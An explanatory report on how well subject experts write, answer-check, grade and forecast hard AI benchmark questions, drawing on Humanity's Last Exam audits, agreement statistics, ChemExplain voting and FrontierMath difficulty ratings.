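# How reliable experts' intuitions are about hard test cases for AI systems

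## What experts are asked to judge, and how their judgement is checked

AI developers and outside researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that every system attempts under the same conditions. Once most systems answer nearly everything on a benchmark correctly, its scores no longer separate them. Test makers then need hard cases, which are questions or scenarios they choose because they expect AI systems, non-experts or both to handle them badly. Test makers seldom have the knowledge to write such cases, so they recruit domain experts, people trained in the subject of the test case, such as virologists or mathematicians, who may know little about AI.

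These experts do some slow, careful work, but they also rely a good deal on intuition, meaning judgement reached from experience without working the case through or running a test. Psychologists have studied the intuitions of doctors, fire commanders, auditors and stock traders for decades, and know a fair amount about when such intuitions are good. Much of that knowledge also applies to experts who help to test AI systems, though their job is newer.

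### Five judgements about one question

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions that nearly 1,000 contributors wrote in over a hundred subjects. For example, hummingbirds have a small paired bone embedded in the sheet of tendon that anchors one of their tail muscles, and one question is how many paired tendons this bone supports. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe the process each question went through, in which somebody had to make a judgement at five points.

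An author writing a question had to judge that it had a single answer, that a quick web search would not find that answer, and that AI systems would get it wrong. The author could check the last judgement at once, because the organisers tested every question on several leading models before submission. A question with an exact answer went forward only if all of them failed. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. This means that models answered correctly in most attempts, though some attempts may have been reworked versions of the same question.

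Reviewers with graduate degrees then rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 5, where 3 meant a challenging question that needs no graduate-level knowledge and 4 meant a graduate-level question. The organisers expected a review to take three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to check an answer if that would take longer than five, so the ratings were close to pure intuition. The ratings also leave open who is supposed to find the question difficult. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the language model Beam a score of 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions that virologists developed and reviewed, compared with a reference score of 21.1% for human experts. On a companion test about human pathogens, the weakest of 13 models scored 48.3%, compared with the experts' reference score of 31%. The human figure there comes from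 subsets of questions matched to each expert, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is wide enough to show that a question can be very hard for specialists and much easier for a model.

The author also had to supply the answer and a written rationale for it. The answer went into the answer key, the set of answers that a test's authors count as correct.

Grading a model's reply is simple when the answer is a number. Phan and colleagues had another AI model compare the reply with an answer key and told it not to attempt the problem itself, so whoever wrote the key had already decided which answer would count as correct. Open-ended replies require far more judgement from the grader. For example, a psychiatrist who rates an AI system's reply to a person in crisis has no answer key.

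Finally, Phan and colleagues forecast how models would do on the exam as a whole. In early 2025 the best model they tested scored 13.4% on the questions without images, and they thought it "plausible" that models would pass 50% by the end of that year. Nobody published a forecast for the hummingbird question. The forecast for the whole exam is hard to score because they gave no probability, so it would not have been shown wrong even if the best model had reached only 45%.

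### Agreement and accuracy

Experts' judgements can be checked for agreement and accuracy. Agreement is how closely experts' judgements of the same case match each other, and accuracy is how closely a judgement matches an outcome or an independently established answer.

Experts can agree and still be wrong, because they may have learned the same mistake. If three anatomists learned about hummingbird tails from the same textbook, and it miscounts the tendons, all three will give the same wrong number. Shared training makes this a practical worry. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) recall an experiment that Kahneman ran with Amos Tversky around 1970. Methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, said what sample size they would choose for various studies. They relied on intuition and chose badly, ignoring rules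 they knew.

Disagreement between experts is more informative about their accuracy than agreement. If two experts give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong. For example, if they differ on 10% of yes-or-no cases, exactly one is wrong on each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 5%. High agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because both experts can make the same mistakes.

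The best check on an expert's judgement is a measured outcome, such as whether the model answered the question or whether novices managed the laboratory task. But outcomes can take a long time to observe, and some are very rare. In *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, Strigini (1996) considered engineers who judge whether safety-critical software will fail, and pointed out that a track record is of little use when failures are rare and predictions are few. He proposed examining how the expert reaches the judgement instead. This is also difficult, because people tend to be unaware of the procedure they follow, even in tasks they do very well.

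Where no outcome is available, someone else can work out the answer independently. This works well in mathematics but less well when the question itself is unclear. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 Vision on Brazil's National Undergraduate Computer Science Exam* (2024), the model kept rejecting the official answer to six multiple-choice questions, which a panel of three experts then assessed. The panel unanimously supported the official answer on three and could not agree on the other three. These were the six most disputed questions, so the split is weak evidence about the exam as a whole. But it shows that qualified reviewers may not agree on an answer that could be used to check the first one.

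Asking other experts for their opinion is cheaper and far more common, but it measures only agreement. Phan and colleagues had experts audit samples of 200 questions, allowed the question writers to reply, and estimated a final disagreement rate of 15.4%. A disagreement may mean that either the answer key or the auditor is wrong.

Another check is to give the same expert the same case twice, which can reveal inconsistency but can't show that consistent answers are correct. Kahneman and Klein count inconsistency as a major weakness of informal judgement, and their most striking evidence is a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using a pool of 861 patients whose diagnoses other people had established. He fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgements, using the test's 11 scales as predictors.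 He then compared the clinicians and the models on new cases, and the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were fitted to. Since each model contained only an approximation of the clinician's own rule, Kahneman and Klein see only one plausible explanation: the clinicians applied their rules so inconsistently that it made them less accurate.

### Measuring agreement

Percentages of agreement can mislead badly when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters judge 100 replies from an AI system:

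| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: safe** | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| **Rater A: unsafe** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The two experts agree on 90% of the replies, which is slightly less than we would expect by chance. Each of them says "safe" 95% of the time. Two people labelling at random at that rate would both say "safe" in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and both say "unsafe" in another 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they would agree 90.5% of the time.

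Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Beyond kappa* sets it out, the calculation starts from the observed agreement *p*ₒ and the agreement *p*ₑ that one would expect if the two raters' verdicts were unrelated. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The figure is so low because ten replies in the table were judged unsafe by only one rater and none were judged unsafe by both.

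Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the expected disagreement. Here the observed disagreement is 0.10. The expected disagreement is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from all 200 (190 "safe" and 10 "unsafe") will differ, which is about 0.0955. Alpha is then 1 − 0.10/0.0955, again about −0.05. It is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can count a large disagreement on a graded scale as worse than a small one.

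Both coefficients depend heavily on how lopsided the verdicts are. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners judged each of 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53, or 88%. Because 52 of those 53 were "yes", kappa was only 0.18. In the paper's rearranged version of the data, the agreed verdicts split 27 to 26, and kappa rose to 0.77 with the same 88% agreement.

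Some statisticians regard this as a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* lays out the objection that raters may say "safe" most of the time because they can see that most replies are safe, yet kappa treats the resulting agreement as chance. A rival coefficient, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a table like the one above, with all the agreement in one cell, where kappa is negative and AC1 stays close to the raw percentage. For the 100 replies, kappa is −0.05 and AC1 is about 0.89. Both are calculated correctly, but kappa is more useful for safety testing because the aim is to find the few bad replies, and it is best read next to the raw table.

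For scores on a scale, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated rather than from the raters. If one grader gives three replies 2, 3 and 4 points and a stricter grader gives them 1, 2 and 3, an ICC for consistency ignores the constant gap and equals 1, while an ICC for absolute agreement counts the gap as error and equals 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a consistency value above the absolute agreement value is a sign of systematic bias between raters.

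The meaning of an ICC also depends on whether it describes one rater or the average of many. A high ICC for a panel's average is no evidence that any one member's score is reliable. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 people scored six items for accuracy. The ICC was 0.31 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average of the whole group. Under a common guideline, which *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* attributes to Koo and Li, the first is poor (below 0.5) and the second is excellent (above 0.9).

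### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed, while Klein studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition often succeeded. They expected to disagree but found that they largely agreed, particularly about two conditions for reliable intuition.

One condition is a regular environment, in which the cues a person can observe have a stable relationship with what happens next. A burning building probably gives some early sign that it is about to collapse. A share price is different, because any public sign that it was about to rise would already have raised it. The other condition is enough practice to learn the cues, with feedback that is "rapid and unequivocal". A neonatal nurse sees many sick infants and soon finds out which of them had an infection.

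People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments where this happens. They also borrow the example of an early 20th-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he spread the infection himself, and the resulting cases seemed to confirm his predictions.

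They add that expertise is usually patchy. An auditor may be reliable on accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud, and will not necessarily know where their competence ends. Their confidence is little help, because a wrong intuition feels much like a right one. Others have reached similar conclusions. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions, and Strigini had arrived at a similar list of conditions for software safety. He observed that to believe an expert who says a product will fail less than once in a billion hours, one would have to suppose that the expert had watched several products that convincingly performed that well.

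Of the five judgements about a test question, supplying the answer comes closest to meeting both conditions. Hummingbird anatomy is stable, and an anatomist has spent years studying specimens and being corrected by colleagues. A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein cite, lists physicists and mathematicians among the professions with genuine expertise. But hard questions are deliberately set at the edge of a subject, where fewer people can correct the author. Phan and colleagues, for example, accepted questions that drew on contributors' own unpublished research.

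Writing the question also looks favourable, at least on feedback, since authors learned straight away whether the models had failed. But the environment is wicked insofar as this feedback can mislead. If an author's answer is wrong and a model gives the right one, the system records a failure by the model, and the author gets the same encouraging signal as for a good question.

Reviewers who rate difficulty get much less feedback to learn from. Teaching may have made them good at judging what students find hard, but that is a related task, not the same one. A reviewer who spends four minutes on a question and passes it on may never learn how other specialists would have done on it.

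Graders of open-ended replies seldom learn what happened to the person who received the reply. Shanteau lists psychiatrists among the professions in which experienced people performed poorly. Strigini thought it more reasonable to believe an expert who predicts that a system will fall short than one who vouches for it, because the expert predicting failure is more likely to have seen such failures. If that carries over to grading, a grade of "unsafe" deserves somewhat more weight than a grade of "safe".

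Forecasting has the slowest feedback of the five. Philip Tetlock's long study found that political experts' long-range predictions were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, which Kahneman and Klein take as evidence that the events themselves were unpredictable. AI adds another difficulty because the systems change within months. A contributor who learned in 2024 what defeated that year's models may have learned cues that mean little for their successors. This weakens the first condition for anyone who writes questions to defeat AI, rates their difficulty for AI or predicts the results. How much weaker it becomes is an empirical question, because the models' improvement may itself be regular. Phan and colleagues based their forecast on earlier benchmarks, on which models had gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores in a short time. A forecaster could be roughly right about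 how many more questions models will solve without knowing which ones.

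## Subject experts writing the answers to the hardest test questions

Of all the judgements experts make about test questions, they should be best at supplying the right answer. Several groups have rechecked the answers in Humanity's Last Exam. They objected to between 15% and 43% of the questions they considered, depending on the subject and on what they counted as a fault. A wrong answer in the key usually makes AI systems look weaker than they are, because a system that answers correctly gets no credit.

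### How wrong answers get into the exam

GPQA, an expert-written benchmark from 2023, has 448 graduate-level questions. Humanity's Last Exam is more than five times as large. To attract question writers for it, Phan and colleagues offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. Questions that the models answered correctly did not qualify for either reward.

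A question passed the screening only if GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all failed to answer it correctly, along with two more models if it had no images. For multiple-choice questions, one model was allowed to succeed, since it might have guessed. A question with a wrong answer attached passed almost automatically, however easy it was, because even a correct reply counted as a failure.

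The filter can greatly increase the share of questions with wrong answers. Suppose that question writers attached a wrong answer in 5% of their attempts, and that 99% of those attempts passed. About 13,000 of all 70,000 attempts (18.6%) passed. Wrong answers would then make up 0.05 × 0.99 = 4.95% of all attempts but 4.95/18.6, or about 27%, of the questions that passed. The 5% is an assumption, and nobody knows the real figure. If it were 2%, the share among questions that passed would still be 11%.

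The human reviewers who came next had little chance of removing them all. Reading 13,000 questions once, at four minutes each, takes about 870 hours, and working through them would take far longer. Phan and colleagues asked reviewers to check that each answer was plausible, and excused those who didn't know enough to judge even this. Reviewers who doubted an answer could mark the question "unsure". Each question received one to three of these reviews, and then the organisers and their most thorough reviewers picked the best questions. The scale for this second round ranks questions mainly by how challenging and interesting they are, and a question could get the top grade without anyone having verified its answer.

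### The dispute over biology and chemistry

Before the release, Phan and colleagues had experts from leading American research universities audit 200 questions and their answers. The experts looked for kinds of question that tended to be imprecise, such as those whose answer depended on rounding. The organisers removed or revised similar questions across the exam, and the experts then audited a fresh 200. The 15.4% disagreement rate comes from this process. With a sample of 200, chance could move that rate by about five percentage points either way. The audits were also internal, since the paper lists the auditors as working at Scale AI, which made the exam with the Center for AI Safety.

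In July 2025, FutureHouse, an outside research organisation that develops AI tools for science, reached a harsher verdict on the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. It checked them using an AI agent that searches scientific papers, along with some independent experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% were open to interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives 29% for the first group and describes those answers as incorrect or misleading, a slightly milder charge.

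Phan and colleagues responded with a review of their own, covering a subset of questions in biology, chemistry and health. They found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. If a single dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed, the figure rose to 25%, and they regard that rule as close to FutureHouse's method. They also gave three reasons why an outside check might overstate the problem:

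- One reviewer may not know the decisive source. In several cases a reviewer produced something that the others had missed, such as a paper from decades earlier.
- Some questions rest on the contributor's own experiments, so a search of the literature can't confirm the answer.
- Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option on the list, and a reviewer who looks for a perfect answer will object to all of them.

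The point about missed sources is a good objection to any audit that relies on one expert per question. The point about unpublished experiments is weaker. It explains why the literature might not address an answer, but Ríos describes answers that the literature contradicts. A new experiment can overturn earlier findings, but if only the author has seen the results, nobody else can catch the author's mistakes, and the exam's rules call for answers that domain experts accept.

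The organisers' method may also understate the problem. They let the writer of a disputed question argue back, which can correct a careless auditor. But the writer may have a prize and a co-authorship that depend on the question, and knows more about it than an auditor who first saw it that week, so some auditors probably gave way when they should not have.

Even the lower figure of 18% means that experts contest nearly one in five of these answers, so the gap between 18% and 30% matters less than it may seem. Phan and colleagues consider such disagreement normal for difficult material and point out that physicians often disagree about complex health topics. They are probably right about physicians, but a topic on which physicians often disagree is a poor fit for an exam that accepts only one answer.

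### Why errors gather among the unsolved questions

A few wrong answers in the answer key do little harm while models are weak but much more as they improve, because models solve more of the sound questions and the faulty ones make up a growing share of those left unsolved.

Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key, *f* the share of those that a model "fails", and *s* the share of sound questions that it solves. Wrong keys produce *ef* of the failures and real mistakes produce (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*), so the share of failures that come from wrong keys is

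*ef* / (*ef* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*))

Suppose that 5% of the answer keys are wrong and the model fails 99% of those questions, matching the wrong answer by luck on the other 1%. A weak model that solves 10% of the sound questions fails 4.95% of the exam because of wrong keys and 85.5% because of its own mistakes. Wrong keys account for 4.95/90.45, or about 5%, of its failures. If a later model solves 95% of the sound questions, it fails only 4.75% of the exam through its own mistakes but still fails 4.95% because of wrong keys. The table also shows the results if 15.4% of the keys are wrong. That figure counts every answer that experts disputed in the audit as an error, so it is probably too pessimistic.

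| Sound questions the model solves | Failures due to wrong keys, if 5% are wrong | Failures due to wrong keys, if 15.4% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 17% |
| 80% | 21% | 47% |
| 95% | 51% | 78% |

The models that Phan and colleagues tested in early 2025 belong near the top row. Someone who studied their failures to learn what AI found difficult would mostly have been looking at real failures. For a model in the bottom row, at least half of the apparent failures would be mistakes by the people who wrote the test. Making a new, harder test from the questions that every model still fails would worsen the problem, because a higher proportion of those questions would have errors.

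### The physics re-grading

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), mostly physicists at Yale University, gave GPT-5.6-Sol the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam that have no images. The model had up to five attempts at each question and failed 98, meaning that the grader rejected all five answers. Physics PhD students attributed 86 of these failures to a faulty question or answer key, four to the grader rejecting a correct answer, and only eight to the model.

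Some of the faults are simple slips. One question concerns the angles between stars as seen by two observers, and asks for a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither quantity can be negative, so the ratio can't be either, yet the answer key gave −√2. The author did the algebra correctly but made an arithmetic error at the end, and the answer should have been 2 − √2. A reviewer could have spotted this in well under five minutes by checking whether the answer was possible.

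Errors were concentrated among the questions the model failed, which explains part of the 86 but not all of it. If only 15.4% of the 202 questions were faulty, the students could have found at most about 31, even if the model had failed every faulty one. Eighty-six is 43% of the set, and the students did not examine the 104 questions on which the model had matched the key. The physics questions may be worse than the rest of the exam. Ansari and colleagues also defined a fault broadly, including any missing assumption that a reader needed and couldn't infer. They settled disputes with a third reviewer, so the question writers had no chance to defend their questions.

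Another possible reason is that the students saw the model's response and an AI-generated preliminary review alongside the question and the answer key. This probably helped them find real errors, since a worked alternative shows where to look. It may also have led them to accept a confidently worded argument they would not have made themselves.

Two students reviewed 84 of the 98 failed questions and disagreed on 24, so their agreement was modest. In 13 of those cases, one student blamed the question and the other blamed the model. These disagreements matter most here, but at least 73 of the 86 "faulty" verdicts don't depend on how the third reviewer settled them, so the main finding holds.

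The students were worse at identifying the exceptions. They agreed on 60 of 84 questions (71%), but "faulty question" was such a common verdict that they would often have agreed by chance. Only 12 of the 98 questions ended up with any other verdict, so the two students can have agreed on another verdict at most 12 times. Even if they did so all 12 times, Krippendorff's alpha for "faulty question" against everything else would be only about 0.30.

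Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 questions and tested the model again. Its average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but a large rise was almost guaranteed because the model had already failed the removed questions repeatedly. If it had scored zero on all 86 at first, dropping them would by itself have raised the average to about 82%. The rise therefore adds little evidence that the exam understated the model's ability, and the case for that claim depends on the students' verdicts.

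The team avoided this problem with CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions written by researchers in condensed matter theory, the part of physics that deals with solids and liquids. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions, regardless of the model's answers, and outlined their own approach before reading the answer key. They could use AI tools but had to verify the results themselves. They found faults in 30 questions, fixed 29 of them and dropped the other. Each question had only one reviewer, so the objection that Phan and colleagues raised against FutureHouse could also be raised against this figure.

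Many of these faulty questions must still have had a usable answer. Before the repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol's answers matched the original key in 61% of attempts. The 20 sound questions can account for at most 40 of those percentage points, so at least 21 came from the 30 faulty ones, which means the model matched the key in at least a third of its attempts at faulty questions. The 99% failure rate in the calculation above is reasonable when the key is plainly wrong, but it is too high when the question is loosely worded, because a good physicist or model may make the same assumptions as the author.

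One example is a question from CritPt, another physics benchmark, in which specialists found faults in 21 of the 56 questions they reviewed. The question asks for the lowest energy of a system of quantum spins to three decimal places, but it doesn't specify which of two common conventions to use when writing the system's equation. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. An author who has used the same convention for years may not notice that it is missing. Unlike the arithmetic slip, this error comes partly from the author's expertise. Ansari and colleagues note that the AI developer Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements. Anthropic gains when its models score higher, but both efforts found problems with the benchmark's questions.

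Expert-written problems can contain many errors even in mathematics, where answers should be easiest to get right because a competent colleague can check each step. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that the research organisation Epoch AI collected from mathematicians. An early estimate was that about 5% of the problems contained errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of them. The early estimate would have led readers to expect a far smaller correction, though the two figures may not count the same kinds of fault, and a problem can need correcting even when its final answer is right.

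### When asking more experts helps

Two more physicists would have been very unlikely to both make the same arithmetic error on the question about the stars. Several experts who answer independently can be much more accurate together than any one of them, as a chemistry benchmark shows.

Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *ChemExplain*, used AI models to turn 383 published papers into 1,180 multiple-choice questions. Each question shows a molecule or a reaction, states an observed effect and offers four explanations. The correct answer is the explanation given in the source paper. Eight chemists, five of them faculty members, answered 600 of the questions without seeing the papers. They averaged 73.3%, with individual scores ranging from 68.3% to 80.0%. That accuracy would be poor for an answer key, because about a quarter of the answers would be wrong.

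Together they did far better. At least five of the eight chose the official answer on 94.0% of the 600 questions, and the most popular answer matched the official one on all but two (99.7%).

The vote worked so well because the chemists made different mistakes. Two or three of them were wrong on 414 of the questions, but on 321 of those they did not all choose the same wrong option, so the wrong votes were split and the right answer could win without a majority. Much of the difference in their mistakes comes from specialisation. One organic chemist scored 94.1% on questions he considered within his field and 42.3% on the rest. His errors mostly reflected what he had not studied, so a colleague from another field could make up for them.

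The chemists' mistakes overlapped even less than chance would predict. If each had been right on a random 73.3% of the questions, at least five of the eight would have been right on about 86% of them, compared with the actual 94.0%. This is unusual, because most tests contain some questions that nearly everybody gets wrong. The selection of questions may have contributed, since an AI judge had already rejected 84 of 1,264 candidate questions for low quality, and one of its criteria was whether another option could be defended equally well. A panel of eight would probably gain less on Humanity's Last Exam, whose question writers were aiming for the edge of human knowledge.

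Pooling experts' answers can't remove errors they share. Suppose each expert answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the majority decides. In one case, all their mistakes are independent. In the other, half of each expert's mistakes are shared, so all the experts are wrong together on 10% of the questions, and their other mistakes are independent.

| Number of experts | Majority correct, all mistakes independent | Majority correct, half of the mistakes shared |
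|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 9 | 98% | 90% |
| Very many | 100% | 90% |

If the experts all make the same mistake on 10% of questions, the panel's accuracy can't exceed 90%, however many experts join. They agree on the wrong answer to those questions, so no disagreement reveals the error.

ChemExplain can't measure how often this happens, because its official answers come from chemists too. If a paper's author and the panel had all learned the same mistake, the vote would count as a success. The missing convention in the CritPt question carries a similar risk. Colleagues from the question writer's own subfield might all assume the same convention without thinking and confirm the answer, while a physicist from a neighbouring subfield would be more likely to ask what the question meant. A mixed panel is better at finding such faults than a larger panel of close colleagues.

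AI assistance can also turn independent mistakes into shared ones. FutureHouse's agent judged answers against published papers, so it would tend to repeat any error shared by those papers. In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, every student could read the AI-generated review. If the review contained a bad argument against an answer key, two students could both accept it, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than if each had worked out the answer alone.

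## Mathematicians judging which problems AI will find hard

Nobody has a procedure for working out how hard a mathematics problem will be for an AI system, so problem authors have to estimate it. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, is an unusually good check on these estimates because mathematicians judged the problems' difficulty in advance and models have since solved nearly all of the hardest ones.

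Experts may misjudge how soon AI will solve the problems or which ones it will solve first. An expert who expects AI to solve one problem in five years and another in ten is wrong about the dates if it solves both within two, but may still be right about the order. A test maker who wants to distinguish between today's models mostly needs the order to be right, while one who wants a test to last for years also needs the dates to be right.

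### What mathematicians said at the launch

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced the *FrontierMath* benchmark in November 2024, after more than 60 mathematicians had contributed to it. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for errors and ambiguities and assessed its difficulty rating. According to Scientific American, the first three tiers covered undergraduate, graduate and research-level challenges, and Epoch AI later added a fourth tier meant to challenge even academic mathematicians.

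None of the six models that Epoch AI tested for the launch solved more than 2% of the problems. The announcement also quotes two winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, who had looked at some of the research-level problems. Terence Tao called them extremely challenging. He thought that in the near term, solving them without a real expert in the area would require "a semi-expert like a graduate student in a related field" working with a modern AI system and a lot of algebra software. Timothy Gowers said that the problems he saw were outside his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. He said they seemed to be at a different level of difficulty from those of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the top contest for school students.

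These comments are hard to score as forecasts. The announcement quotes neither man on how long AI would take to solve the problems, and Tao's "near term" has no end date. Gowers was describing how hard he found the problems himself. Tao did imply that AI would need a human partner for a while, and Scientific American reports that by April 2025 the model o4-mini was solving around 20% of the questions. But that figure covers all three tiers, and Tao had looked at some of the harder problems.

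Both men gave more definite views in Epoch AI's interviews with four mathematicians around the same time. All four thought that AI could in principle automate mathematical research. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed that it would overtake humans in about ten years. He put little weight on claims that AI would never understand mathematics, because strong chess players had told him decades earlier that computers would soon stop improving. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years.

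In July 2026, less than two years after the launch, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* credited AI systems with "significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics". Its example was the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A few such results may not count as unassisted research in the sense Tao meant, but they came much sooner than his answer suggests.

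### How quickly the hardest tier fell

Tier 4 gives the clearest record of the speed. In a September 2026 article, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the technology outlet QbitAI puts the best score at the July 2025 launch at about 5%. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3% for o4-mini that month, which corresponds to three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private for testing. Scores then rose as follows:

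| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | original | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | corrected | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The GPT-5.4 Pro figure comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and the last row from QbitAI. According to QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra later solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

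The first and last rows are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in between. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the June 2026 update corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven, leaving 43, of which 31 were unchanged. Two of the 43 are public, so at least 29 unchanged problems were in the private test set. Astra failed only one problem in the whole test, so it solved at least 28 of the unchanged ones. The best model at launch had solved three problems in total. The corrections may have added to the final score, but they can't explain most of the rise.

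Another possible explanation is that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld, the opposite of what one would expect if it had benefited from seeing the answers. Astra missed so few problems that it must have solved nearly all the withheld ones too.

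### Which problems fell first

The order in which AI solved the problems looks much closer to what mathematicians expected. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4, which mathematicians considered the hardest. The gap is modest, though, and Tier 4 has only 48 problems, so chance could move the model's score on it by about 14 percentage points either way.

For the first three tiers, problem authors rated from 1 to 5 how much background knowledge, precise execution and creative problem solving each problem required. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that most models did worse on problems rated higher for background knowledge and precision. The authors' ratings therefore gave some indication of what AI would find difficult.

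Epoch AI is less sure that the benchmark tests creativity. Techniques that solve FrontierMath problems often appear in the mathematical literature without the problem's author realising it. An author may rate a problem high for creativity because they had to invent the solution, while a model reaches the same solution using a technique from a paper the author never read. The mistake is about what the literature contains more than about the problem, and an expert can't easily notice it.

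The result for background knowledge is compatible with knowledge being where models are strongest. *Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025) describes o3-mini as erudite but lacking in precision and creativity. A model can know far more than any one mathematician and still do worse as problems demand more knowledge, just as a strong weightlifter still finds 100 kg harder than 50 kg.

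Even perfect ratings could not have predicted every success, because a model doesn't solve the same problems each time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one through the web app and one on Epoch AI's own testing software. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each run, including two that it missed in the other. The set-ups differed somewhat, but some of the variation was probably luck.

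School competitions provide a cleaner comparison. Epoch AI combined two sources of difficulty ratings, one from the teaching company Art of Problem Solving and the other from Evan Chen, who coaches the American IMO team. It then compared the ratings with models' results on 2025 contests, from the American AIME contest up to the IMO:

| Difficulty rating | Best results by AI on 2025 problems |
|---|---|
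| 2 to 5 | several models above 95% at each rating |
| 6 | 69% |
| 7 | at least one model solved each of the five problems |
| 8 | at least one model solved each of the four problems |
| 9 | no model solved either of the two problems |

The results follow the ratings closely, though very few problems have the highest ratings. Epoch AI also tested the public version of the model Deep Think on two problems from the 2024 IMO, rated 8 and 9. It failed all ten attempts at each, so a strong model could still fail a problem rated 8.

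Chen's ratings would also have been useful for predicting the 2025 IMO. By May that year, Deep Think had solved a problem he considered medium-hard, which Epoch AI took as evidence that AI could already solve some problems of that difficulty. At the IMO, the best systems solved all five problems he rated 7 or 8, but not the one he rated 9.

Olympiad problems are a favourable case for human judgement because they draw on a limited syllabus and coaches can see every year how many contestants solved each one. Kahneman and Klein consider this kind of feedback necessary for good intuition. The mathematicians who write FrontierMath problems get much less feedback, because few people ever attempt their problems.

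### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI's later *FrontierMath: Open Problems* introduces a pilot set of 14 unsolved problems that professional mathematicians had attempted, chosen so that a computer program can check any proposed answer. Contributors placed each problem in one of four tiers: moderately interesting, solid result, major advance and breakthrough. They also estimated how many mathematicians had seriously attempted each problem, with estimates ranging from 2–4 to 50–100.

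The contributors judged difficulty most directly by guessing how long the mathematician best placed to solve the problem would need to work on it full time to have a 50% chance of success. Their guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. The contributors generally warned that these numbers might be no better than noise, but Epoch AI thought the range was wide enough for them to be at least slightly informative.

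The first problem that AI solved came from the lowest of the four tiers. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, it was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and tried several times to prove without success. Brian had expected a solution to merit publication in a standard specialist journal, and he still thought so after seeing the AI's solution.

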